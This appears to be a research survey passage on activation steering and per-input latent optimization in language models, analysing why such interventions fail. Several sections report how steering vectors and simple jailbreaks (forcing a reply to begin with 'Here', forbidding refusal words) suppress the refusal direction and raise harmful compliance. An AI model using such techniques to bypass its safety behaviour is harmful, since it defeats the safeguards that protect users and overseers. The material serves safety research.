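A small example shows how the two can mix. Let q be the quality of an answer, let x₁ to x₄₀₉₅ be details that have nothing to do with quality, and let the score be

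S = 32q + 0.5 (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₉₅)

On ordinary inputs, the quality q varies by about 1 and each detail x by about 0.01, independently of the others. Quality therefore accounts for 99.99% of the variation in the score, and the score would look nearly perfect in any test on ordinary inputs. But a gradient step of length 1 raises the score by 45, with only half of the increase coming from q and the other half from moving all 4,095 details slightly in the same direction.

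This step improves quality by 0.7, while a random step would typically change it by less than 0.02, so an experimenter would rightly report that the gradient finds better answers. But once the answer is as good as the model can make it, q can't rise, and everything the optimizer gains comes from the irrelevant details. A running average would not help here either, because this spurious part of the gradient never changes direction.

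One result from Vaeth and colleagues looks like such a mixture. When they guided a publicly available diffusion model toward female faces, their classifier labeled more than 99% of the images as female. In examples where the unguided model produced a man, the guidance changed the face only slightly.

In the formula, the irrelevant details are harmless unless the network that writes the answer also responds to them. Each detail has moved by 0.011, about as much as it normally varies, so checking any one of them would reveal nothing wrong. But ordinary inputs never move all 4,095 the same way at once. The details' combined shift is about 70 times its usual size, and the later layers receive an activation unlike any in their training.

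## The case that its failures come from unfamiliar activations

In that example, the score incorrectly rewarded the irrelevant details, but the later layers wrote the answer. On a third view, the failure occurs in those layers. Training adjusts them only on activations that the earlier layers compute from ordinary text, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible activations. The later layers still produce an output from any other activation, but training never corrected that output.

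On this view, a large enough change to the activations, even in a random direction, could spoil an answer, so it doesn't matter which score is optimized or who chose it. A better reward model might reject the spoiled answer, but it wouldn't help the later layers process the unfamiliar activation that led to it.

Unfamiliar activations can't explain every failure of per-input optimization. This explanation hardly applies to LatentSeek and ∇-Reasoner, which pass on only ordinary tokens, but it applies more to GradCuit, Plug and Play and LTPO.

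### An older version of the worry

Engineers met a similar problem in offline model-based optimization. They start with a fixed set of past designs and measured results, such as robot shapes and how well each one walked. They train a neural network to predict the result from the design, then change a design by gradient ascent to raise the prediction. Nobody builds the intermediate designs, so nothing corrects the network's errors.

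A network's errors can mislead an optimizer even if they average out to zero. Suppose every familiar design has a true value of 0, and the network's errors on these designs have a standard deviation of 0.1. Every unfamiliar design has a true value of −1, and the errors on these have a standard deviation of 1. If an optimizer compares 100 designs of each kind, the highest predicted value will be about 0.25 among the familiar designs and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The optimizer will therefore pick an unfamiliar design, with a true value of −1, almost every time.

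Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues designed conservative objective models (2021) to address this problem, on the premise that gradient ascent finds inputs whose values a learned model overestimates. During training, they run gradient ascent on the network's predictions to find designs it may overrate, then train it to predict lower values for those designs and higher values for designs in the data.

In design problems, the learned network computes the score, so failing on unfamiliar inputs and having a flawed score are the same fault. In a language model, learned layers also produce the answer, and the optimizer selects among errors in those layers only by their effect on the score. These layers' errors on unfamiliar activations could therefore make an answer worse, make it better, or leave it unchanged.

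### Activations that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering a model almost surely gives it activations that no prompt could have given it. The basic reason is that a vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many prompts, and their activations are separate points in a continuous space. Nothing about steering makes a shifted point land on another one.

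The proof assumes a smooth activation function such as GELU, which makes every activation a real-analytic function of the model's weights (near any point, the function equals its Taylor series). The squared distance between the steered activation from one prompt and the ordinary activation from another is then also real-analytic. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero, so if the weights come from a continuous distribution, the two activations match with probability zero. Since there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the chance that any pair matches is also zero. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends this from random starting weights to models trained for a finite number of steps.

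Mishra and colleagues cover three kinds of steering vector:

- **Random vectors** almost surely give activations that match no prompt's.
- **Extracted vectors**, computed as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, depend on the weights, so they aren't independent random draws. The result still holds if each set has at least two prompts.
- **Adversarial vectors** can force a match at one token position, because someone can choose the exact difference between two activations. If the software adds the same vector at the next position, the activations there almost surely differ.

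Per-input optimization doesn't quite fit any of the three. An optimizer that chooses a separate vector for each position could in principle copy another prompt's activations in full, but no score in the methods above rewards doing so.

An activation that no prompt produces is less worrying than it sounds, because it may still be close to one that a prompt does produce. Similarly, adding a random amount to a whole number almost surely gives a number that isn't whole, but the result is never more than 0.5 away from the nearest whole number. The theorems by Mishra and colleagues concern exact matches between real numbers and leave open how close a steered activation comes to a natural one. They apply equally to a steering vector too small to change any word of the answer. The proofs also don't cover the rounding that computers do, though the experimental results held up in a model that stores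 its weights in 4 bits.

An activation can also be unfamiliar even if it is reachable, meaning that some prompt can produce it. For example, training on ordinary text does little to prepare the later layers for the activations that a prompt of 500 random tokens produces.

Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations in three small models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they instead picked the token with the nearest activations at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. So the steered activations had moved well away from the original prompt's activations without coming closer to those of any other prompt of that length.

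They also tried to reproduce the steered activations with text by putting up to 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt. With enough examples the model began to comply, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Text can therefore produce the same kind of behavior as steering even when it can't reproduce the activations. Making Llama 3 8B begin its reply with "Here" raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% they got by steering.

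### The activation manifold and validity decay

Researchers need to describe the region of familiar activations before they can connect distance from it with damage. They usually describe it as an activation manifold, a curved set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this description to explain why stronger steering tends to make text incoherent.

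They assume that ordinary activations lie on or near the manifold, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further away it is. If the software adds a steering vector at strength m, a validity factor D shrinks the effect of the activation on the output:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation crosses the manifold, L sets how far it can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths each get their own three numbers. The model's preference for the steered trait, in log-odds, is then

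preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

where α measures how well the vector lines up with the trait. For utility, the ability to write a coherent and relevant answer, Xu and colleagues leave out αm, so that only validity decay affects it.

With m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, α = 1 and the other constants set to zero, preference is 0.8 at m = 1, 1.0 at m = 2 and 0.6 at m = 6. Validity at the same points falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.1. Steering harder beyond m = 2 weakens the trait and makes the text less coherent.

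Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using steering vectors and two kinds of weight change. The fits explained an average of 94% to 99% of the variation, depending on the method. The lowest single result was 83%, for one method on one dataset.

These close fits are weaker evidence for a manifold than they appear, because the experiments didn't measure distance to one. They relate steering strength to log-odds, and the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers. It can rise and fall, as in the example, level off if p = 0.5, or keep rising if p is smaller. The measured preference curves mostly level off, and there is a simpler explanation for this. These models rescale their activations before each block of computation, so at very high strengths the steering vector dominates the activations and increasing it further has no effect.

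The measure of utility is also narrow, because it is only the combined probability of two prepared answers, one with the trait and one without. If steering shifts probability from these to an equally good answer in different words, measured utility goes down.

### Straight lines and curved paths

A better test is to move activations between the same two endpoints along different paths. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages formed a ring, with the days in order.

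If a model's activations for the days of the week are evenly spaced around a ring, the midpoint of a straight line between two days three steps apart is only 22% of the radius from the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues compared moving along a straight line with following a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for each day. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

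The table shows how far the output probabilities were from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs, added up over the whole route. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They then reversed the experiment, making it resemble per-input optimization. They chose a series of natural outputs and had an optimizer search for activations that would produce them. The activations it found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. When the outputs were days, the activations matched 77% of the curve's variation, compared with 42% for the line. This suggests that an optimizer with a natural target may find familiar activations without being forced to. But the search could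 use only 32 dimensions, chosen because ordinary activations vary most along them, so it couldn't reach most unfamiliar activations.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict numbers with the same average and spread. They then steered its predictions from an average of 300 toward 700. A straight-line push that reached an average of 500 also made the predictions much more spread out, while a path along the manifold largely preserved the spread. An optimizer that scored only the average would have rated the straight-line push a success despite this side effect.

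Steering along a curved path doesn't always give better results. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find paths that change the output gradually, without telling it which activations belong to which answer. Its paths gave more natural outputs than the alternatives on days and months, but not on letters and ages. They claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold exists, not that a true one does. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its curved steering helps most where the manifold bends sharply, as expected from the geometry.

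The ring may be partly an illusion, however. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for anything that occupies the gaps between the days. Time of day seemed a likely candidate, since Monday night is close to Tuesday, but mentioning a time moved the activation by at most 6 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Uncertainty between two days moved the activation toward the centre rather than across to the other day. In about 33,000 web page excerpts, the activations formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding words cause for all seven days.

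They also measured how strongly the later layers react to small changes, and found the weakest reactions at the seven days and stronger ones in between. When they steered around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next. The smooth transitions appeared only at layer 28 of 32, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered and little computation remains before the output.

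These results are evidence against a smooth manifold, but they fit the broader claim about unfamiliar activations rather well. Ordinary activations occupy small regions, and the network is more erratic outside them. Gupta and colleagues caution that part of the pattern comes from the probabilities of the day names, and that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a familiar activation. The switch between days is also a mild failure, since the model still ends up at a sensible day.

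### Dormant pathways

Interpretability researchers routinely alter activations to find out what a network uses them for, so unfamiliar activations concern them too. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common techniques and found that each moved activations away from their natural distribution. One technique replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which Saiyed and colleagues also did to try to block attacks.

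Combining parts of two natural activations can easily produce one outside the natural set by accident. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both in the disc, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from what they call pernicious divergence. A change is harmless to a computation if it doesn't affect the result. For example, if W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, then adding v to the activations h has no effect on that layer's output, however large v is, because W(h + v) = Wh. A pernicious change activates a pathway that is inactive on all ordinary inputs. They illustrate this with activations of four numbers, but two numbers are enough to show it.

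Let an activation be a pair (x, y), and suppose x and y are always equal on ordinary inputs, anywhere from 0 to 1. The next layer computes

score = x + 5 × max(0, x − y − 0.2)

and the model answers "yes" if the score is above 0.6. On ordinary inputs x − y is 0, so the second term is always zero and the score is just x. Training cannot correct the factor of 5, because a unit that never activates gives it no gradient. The factor could just as well be 500.

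| Activation | Distance from ordinary inputs | Dormant term | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Yes |

The second and third activations are equally far from the ordinary ones, and each of their coordinates is within its usual range, but only one of the two changes has any effect, and it flips the answer.

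An optimizer raising the score from (0.5, 0.5) starts with a gradient of (1, 0), so it increases only x. If it stops soon after the score passes 0.6, the dormant unit stays inactive. Past x = 0.7, the unit activates and the gradient becomes (6, −5), which points away from the ordinary inputs. At (0.8, 0.5), the score is already higher than that of any ordinary input.

Testing may not reveal such a pathway. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, an intervention looks successful until a separate context value rises above 0.75, and then the network switches to a third, unrelated answer. Ordinarily, the network would switch to that answer only if the value exceeded 1. A developer who tested only contexts below 0.75 would not see the switch.

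### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Nobody knows which pathways in a real language model are dormant, so it is hard to tell whether an intervention used one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by planting their own pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. These pathways stay inactive on every prompt in their tests. They then altered activations to make a model change "he" to "she", or "is" to "are", and switched the planted pathways off to see whether the change survived. If it didn't, the intervention had relied on the planted pathways to produce the right answer.

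This let them score detectors against known answers in about 1.4 million interventions. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. The simplest detector measures the distance from the altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour. Their own detector forces every neuron after the altered activation back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. A variant first projects the later activity onto a small region of similar natural activity, to catch unusual combinations of normal values.

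The table gives results for the pronoun task with two kinds of pathway. One spreads its signal over 64 neurons and can push them outside their normal ranges. The other uses 128 neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

| Model | Out of range: distance | Out of range: clamping | Within range: distance | Within range: clamping | Within range: projection and clamping |
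|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Distance from natural activations did worse than guessing throughout, because wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking alteration change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Clamping worked well on out-of-range pathways, though it was built to detect those. No detector was reliable on within-range pathways.

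The result most relevant to optimization concerns distributed alignment search, a technique that uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space that controls an answer. When Liu and Chen trained such a direction in a model with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task went through them, leaving aside the within-range kind. On the choice between "is" and "are", the share was as low as 0.2% in GPT-2 and as high as 76% in Qwen. The search apparently takes whichever route is easier. Directions trained without any planted pathways also woke them if Liu and Chen later applied the directions too strongly. (A penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share in GPT-2's pronoun task to under 5%.)

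This shows what gradient search does when a strong dormant pathway is available, but not that real models have many such pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen, where about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious in one test that barred the search from the most important directions. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used within-range pathways, so it would have missed nearly all wrong-mechanism reliance on those pathways.

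A correct answer produced by the wrong mechanism is good enough for someone who only wants the answer. But relying on the dormant pathway is risky because training never shaped it, so it agrees with the true goal only by chance.

### Leaving the familiar region without harm

Unfamiliar activations don't always make a model fail. The theorems of Mishra and colleagues imply that practically all steering produces activations that no prompt could, yet developers use steering because it often does what they want. Grant and colleagues note that distributed alignment search and simple difference vectors change a model's behavior with high accuracy, even though both push activations off their natural distribution. Even LTPO's noisy placeholder vectors, which match no token, raised average accuracy by a few points.

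Some steering failures are not caused by unfamiliar activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors and found that steering was less reliable when the training examples gave different steering directions, or when the direction poorly separated examples with the behavior from those without it. A fixed vector can point the wrong way for some inputs. Per-input optimization should have this problem less often, since it computes a new direction for each input.

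The claim needs a measure of distance that separates harmful departures from harmless ones, and that researchers can compute without knowing whether the answer was bad. If they call activations "too far from the manifold" only because the answer was bad, the distance doesn't explain the failure. Plain distance treats all directions alike, which *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) identifies as a mistake in existing steering methods. It proposes a measure of damage that takes direction into account, and reports that this measure is a reliable proxy for the loss of performance.

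Another option is to measure how far a change moves the model's predictions. For a small change δ, this is about ½ δᵀGδ, where the matrix G describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. *FishBack* (2026) uses this measure to choose steering directions. On two 8-billion-parameter models, it reduced unwanted changes in the output by a median factor of 1.8 to 3.6 for the same intended effect, at early and middle layers. But the formula is accurate only near the starting point. In the two-number example, the output at (0.5, 0.5) doesn't respond to small changes in y, so the measure is zero for any decrease in y, even though a decrease of 0.3 activates the dormant unit.

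The best candidate is probably a downstream measure like the one Liu and Chen built. It would compare the activity of the later layers with their activity in ordinary runs that give the same output. In the two-number example, this measure flags the dormant unit and ignores the harmless change. It would have to cover not only single neurons but also combinations of them, and nobody can yet cover combinations reliably.

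To test this, researchers could optimize activations for many questions with known answers, then compare runs that reached the same score with changes of the same size. If unfamiliarity causes the failures, the runs with stranger downstream activity should give more wrong answers, and moving that activity back to normal should correct some of them without changing the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) comes fairly close to this test, since it reports how far each intervention pushed a model's activations, how often the model cheated, and how often it solved the task. However, it measured the push on only five tasks, at a single layer, and for steering methods that don't optimize anything for each input.

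## Does the harm come from climbing the score or from moving the activations?

Per-input optimization raises a score and moves activations at the same time. To find out which causes a failure, researchers have to change one part of the loop and keep the rest fixed. The table shows the result expected under each diagnosis for five such changes. "Harm" here means a wrong or unsafe answer that the model would not have given without optimization.

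| Change | Flawed score exploited | Adversarial perturbation | Off-distribution activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Harm disappears | Harm nearly disappears | Harm remains |
| Exact checker replaces the proxy score | Harm disappears | Harm remains only in what the checker ignores | Harm remains only in what the checker ignores |
| Second, independent scorer rates the answers | It disagrees with the first | It disagrees if the change fooled the first scorer | Both give low ratings |
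| More steps | Quality rises, then falls | Harm can come within a few steps | Harm grows with distance moved |
| Activations held near normal ones | Harm remains | Harm mostly remains | Harm disappears |

A random step isn't chosen to raise the score, so it should do no harm if the cause is a flawed score. If the cause is adversarial, it should do almost no harm, because it barely moves the activation along the sensitive direction, as in the 64-fold example. But harm from unfamiliar activations should remain, because a random step takes an activation about as far from ordinary ones as a gradient step of the same length.

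An exact checker has no errors to exploit, so using one prevents any failure that depended on such errors. If the cause is instead an adversarial or unfamiliar activation, the optimizer may still produce broken drafts, but the checker will reject those with wrong answers. The remaining damage would be in qualities it doesn't check, such as readable reasoning. Better accuracy with an exact checker is therefore only weak evidence that a flawed score caused the harm, since all three diagnoses predict it.

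A second scorer with different errors could rate the finished answers without guiding the search. If the optimizer exploited the first scorer's errors, or an adversarial change fooled that scorer, the second should rate the answers lower than the first did. If an adversarial or unfamiliar activation instead disrupted the layers that produce the answer, both scorers should give the answer a low rating.

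If the score is flawed, quality should rise and then fall as the number of steps grows, as it does in best-of-N. Adversarial changes are small by definition, so they could do harm almost immediately. Harm from unfamiliar activations should depend on how far the activations move, so a hundred steps that end near the starting point should do little harm.

Keeping activations close to normal ones rules out unfamiliar activations by definition. It doesn't correct flaws in the score, which best-of-N sampling can exploit without changing any activations. It also blocks an adversarial change only if that change is larger than the limit allows.

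### How GradCuit works

GradCuit comes closest to testing random directions in per-input optimization. Yu and colleagues add the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" to the prompt. They run the extended prompt through the first half of the model's layers and take the hidden states of the added sentence, about 13 vectors. They add an adjustable offset, initially zero, to each vector and pass the result through the remaining layers. Every token of the answer can attend to these vectors.

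In LatentSeek, the gradient for a vector comes only from the one token that the vector produces. In GradCuit, the gradient for vector zᵢ comes from every token of the answer:

gradient = Σ R × ∇ log p(xₜ | prompt, z, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over all positions t, xₜ is the token at that position, R is the reward and the gradient is taken with respect to zᵢ. A token near the end of a solution can therefore influence the update as directly as the first one. Yu and colleagues found the strongest gradients at connecting words such as "because" and "therefore".

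The model supplies the reward by judging whether its own final answer is correct, given the question and the answer but not the reasoning. If it accepts the answer, the reward R is 0 and the software returns that answer. If it rejects the answer, R is −1, and the software makes one update and has the model write a new solution from the start. If the model has still not accepted an answer after ten updates, the software returns the last answer.

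GradCuit averaged 64.5% over five models, two answer formats and three benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond). That was 6.6 points above ordinary step-by-step prompting and 2.4 points above the best competing method, which samples five answers and takes the most common. GradCuit used an average of 2.4 drafts per question. Each figure comes from a single run.

The text also stayed readable in the published examples. One problem is to find an odd number t below 23 such that t + 2 is the inverse of t modulo 23. LatentSeek's revision contained "that that" and gave 20. GradCuit changed its first answer from 20 to the correct 17, in ordinary prose. So moving activations in the middle of a network doesn't necessarily spoil the writing.

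### What the random directions tested

Yu and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, using the boxed answer format on all five models and three benchmarks (15 settings).

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No inserted sentence | 60.5% |
| Inserted sentence, vectors left alone | 62.0% |
| Vectors moved in random directions | 64.2% |
| Vectors moved along the gradient | 66.6% |

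On three of the models, random directions reached 60.6%, slightly above the 60.3% that LatentSeek reached using its gradient. Yu and colleagues conclude that exploring this part of the network can find useful solutions even when the direction isn't optimized.

However, the random version still used the verifier's score to decide when to stop. The software could write up to eleven drafts and return the first one that passed. Khalaf and colleagues showed that selection alone can exploit a flawed score. The version with unadjusted vectors had only one draft, so the random version's extra drafts could account for the entire 2.1-point difference between them.

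The random steps were also far shorter than the gradient steps. GradCuit uses Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each gradient, with a step size of 0.001, so its first step moves each number by about 0.001. Across 13 vectors of 4,096 numbers, the total length of that step is about 0.001 × √53,248, or 0.23. Yu and colleagues scaled each random step to a total length of 0.001, about 230 times shorter. This changes a typical number by 0.000004, and the 16-bit format in which the software stores these vectors would round that change away for any number much larger than 0.001.

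Such a tiny change can still help because, when two tokens are almost equally probable, a small numerical difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the solution may then go differently. The verifier then gets a new draft to judge. If the code follows the published description, the random version is more like resampling than like a random push of equal length, so it doesn't test what happens when activations move far in a random direction.

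As in LatentSeek, each gradient update only makes a rejected solution less likely, and the score matters mainly because it determines which draft ends the search. The gradient adds 2.4 points, which might come from its direction or from moving the activations far enough to produce a substantially different draft.

Best-of-5 used GradCuit's verifier but left the activations unchanged, and it averaged 61.7% in the boxed format, below the random version. Two other differences could also explain the gap. Best-of-5 lacked the inserted sentence, and it sampled at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, while GradCuit always took the most probable token.

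### Equal numbers of scored answers

*LatentWeave* matches the amount of selection more carefully. Like LatentSeek, it adjusts last-layer states, but it works through the solution in four segments, with six updates per segment. For each update, the model writes four continuations and a verifier scores all of them, which makes 96 scored answers in total. The gradient is also more informative than GradCuit's because it compares each continuation's score with the average of the other three.

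On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.9% without optimization, 69.5% when the same verifier chose among 96 independent answers, and 71.5% with the activation updates. Selection accounts for most of the improvement here, and moving the activations adds about two points. The number of scored answers was the same, but the full method, which also puts hints from a small helper model into the prompt, took 52 seconds per example, compared with 31 for best-of-96.

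In one *LatentWeave* experiment, updating only the last 30% of the reasoning steps lowered MathVista accuracy to 58.8%, seven points below the unoptimized model, while updating only the first 30% raised it to 67.0%. Both cases had the same true goal and kind of score, so a flawed score doesn't by itself explain why the location matters. Late changes may leave the model too little text to recover. But updating the whole solution gave the best result, 72.0%, so late updates don't seem harmful when earlier ones come first.

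### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

Fixed steering vectors are a better test of whether moving the activations is harmful by itself, because adding one involves no optimization for the individual input. If adding the vector makes a model less safe, the harm can't come from an optimizer exploiting a score for that input.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The conference version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. Steering with harmless features from a sparse autoencoder had comparable effects. This supports the prediction that moving activations can cause harm even when no score is being optimized. However, how much harm a random vector does presumably depends on its length, and a per-input optimizer may move activations much less.

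Vectors with a meaning can have larger effects, in either direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested a common kind, based on a model's activations for multiple-choice answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite. They gave six models 100 harmful requests while adding the vectors at several strengths. Some requests were plain, and others came with a simple jailbreak that forbade the usual refusal words or made the model begin its reply with a set sentence.

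Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. On plain requests, the change was usually below 15 points. Whether the rate rose or fell often had little to do with what the trait sounds like. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models refuse harmful requests more often, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless ones.

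Li, Fastowski and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a model refuses. Researchers compute this refusal direction by averaging a model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. A vector meant for another trait can point partly along or against this direction.

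Overlap here is the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction. Under the set-sentence jailbreak, it correlated strongly with the effect on safety in five of the six models (−0.92 to −0.95). In the largest, Qwen2.5 32B, a cosine of −0.1 instead of 0 was associated with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength. The smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship. The p-value reported for that model implies only about nine vectors, so these correlations rest on few data points.

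Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, and the average effect on attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models, which suggests that this overlap is not the whole cause of the harm. A vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.2 keeps 98% of its length after the subtraction, so most of it can still affect the model in other ways. The researchers propose that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. A third possibility is that overlap is mostly a marker of vectors that harm safety in some other way.

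### Separating the safety cost

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used gradient descent to learn a better direction to remove, so that a steered model refuses harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered model. They also required the corrected vector to keep its intended effect and not cause more refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over three steered traits and seven kinds of attack.

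| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original steering effect, depending on the model. They also worked against three attacks that the search had not used. Li and Kasneci tried removing two, four or eight directions for one vector on Qwen2.5 7B, but this gave no better balance of safety and steering than removing one.

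Most of the loss in safety can therefore be avoided while still moving the activations. In its general form, the method rescales the corrected vector to its original length, so the activations move just as far as they did without the correction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the off-distribution diagnosis, in which harm depends only on how far the activations move.

The separation has limits. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one trait on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the steering effect reversed. On Qwen2.5 7B, the corrected vectors often lowered attack success below its unsteered level whether the researchers added or subtracted them. The correction apparently also disrupts the attacks in some way that doesn't depend on the sign, because if it only restored a lost push toward refusal, reversing the sign should have reversed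 the benefit.

### A push toward familiar activations

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, used harmless data to build two vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. The compliance vector reduces refusals of harmless requests, and the JSON vector makes a model reply in JSON. On HarmBench, with no jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. That harm far outweighed the possible benefit, because the model had refused only 2% of the harmless requests without the vector. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, though a data format has no obvious connection to safety.

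Both vectors changed the next-token probabilities most at the start of the reply, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to help. If it begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket, it tends to continue from there. Xiong and colleagues also mapped the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts in two dimensions. The compliance vector moved 61% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58%. These percentages are rough because such maps distort distances.

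If the map is right, the steering moved the activations toward the region of harmless requests, which the later layers handle often. Those layers would then be working as trained, but with the wrong information about the request. This is better described as a side effect on a working mechanism. None of the three diagnoses fits well, because the steering did not exploit a score for the input, nobody searched for a sensitive direction, and the harmful prompts ended up closer to a familiar region in at least one respect.

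A per-input optimizer could cause the same side effect. If its score favours replies that get straight to an answer, its updates may point partly against the refusal direction. Researchers could check this by measuring the cosine between the updates and the refusal direction on harmful requests, but none of the papers on per-input optimization report it. Other behaviours would need checking too. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods, found that steering against hallucination shifted models' political views, by up to 21% to the right in some cases and 19% to the left in others.

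### Directions that are unusually sensitive

The adversarial diagnosis assumes that a few directions have outsized effects. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions using curvature, which is how quickly a slope changes. They chose a token that signals the desired behavior, such as the "I" that begins "I can't help with that", and used −log p(token) as a loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, describes its curvature. The paper calls the 15 directions with the strongest curvature sharp and those with the weakest flat.

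The most sharply curved direction measured was 50 to 3,727 times as curved as the least. Azizi and colleagues steered with only the part of an ordinary steering vector that lies along the sharply curved directions, scaled up to the full vector's length. They report that this reversed the intended behavior in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, for 53% to 100% of inputs.

An input counts as a reversal if the undesired token is more probable than the desired one after steering, even if it was already more probable before, so "reversed" is too strong a word for many of these results. A control vector built from random directions gave reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and the sharp vector's rate was no higher than 86% in 19 of the 36 combinations. The clearest differences were on Llama, where the sharp vector reached 100% on refusal at all three layers.

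If sharp directions controlled refusal, subtracting the sharp vector should make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. When Azizi and colleagues subtracted different vectors to make two models comply, the sharp vector worked worst. Llama refused every request. Qwen fully complied with 2%, the same as without steering, and 40% of its replies were partial and incoherent. When they instead subtracted the steering vector with its sharp part removed, Qwen fully complied with 66% of requests. Azizi and colleagues conclude that sharp directions act as noise.

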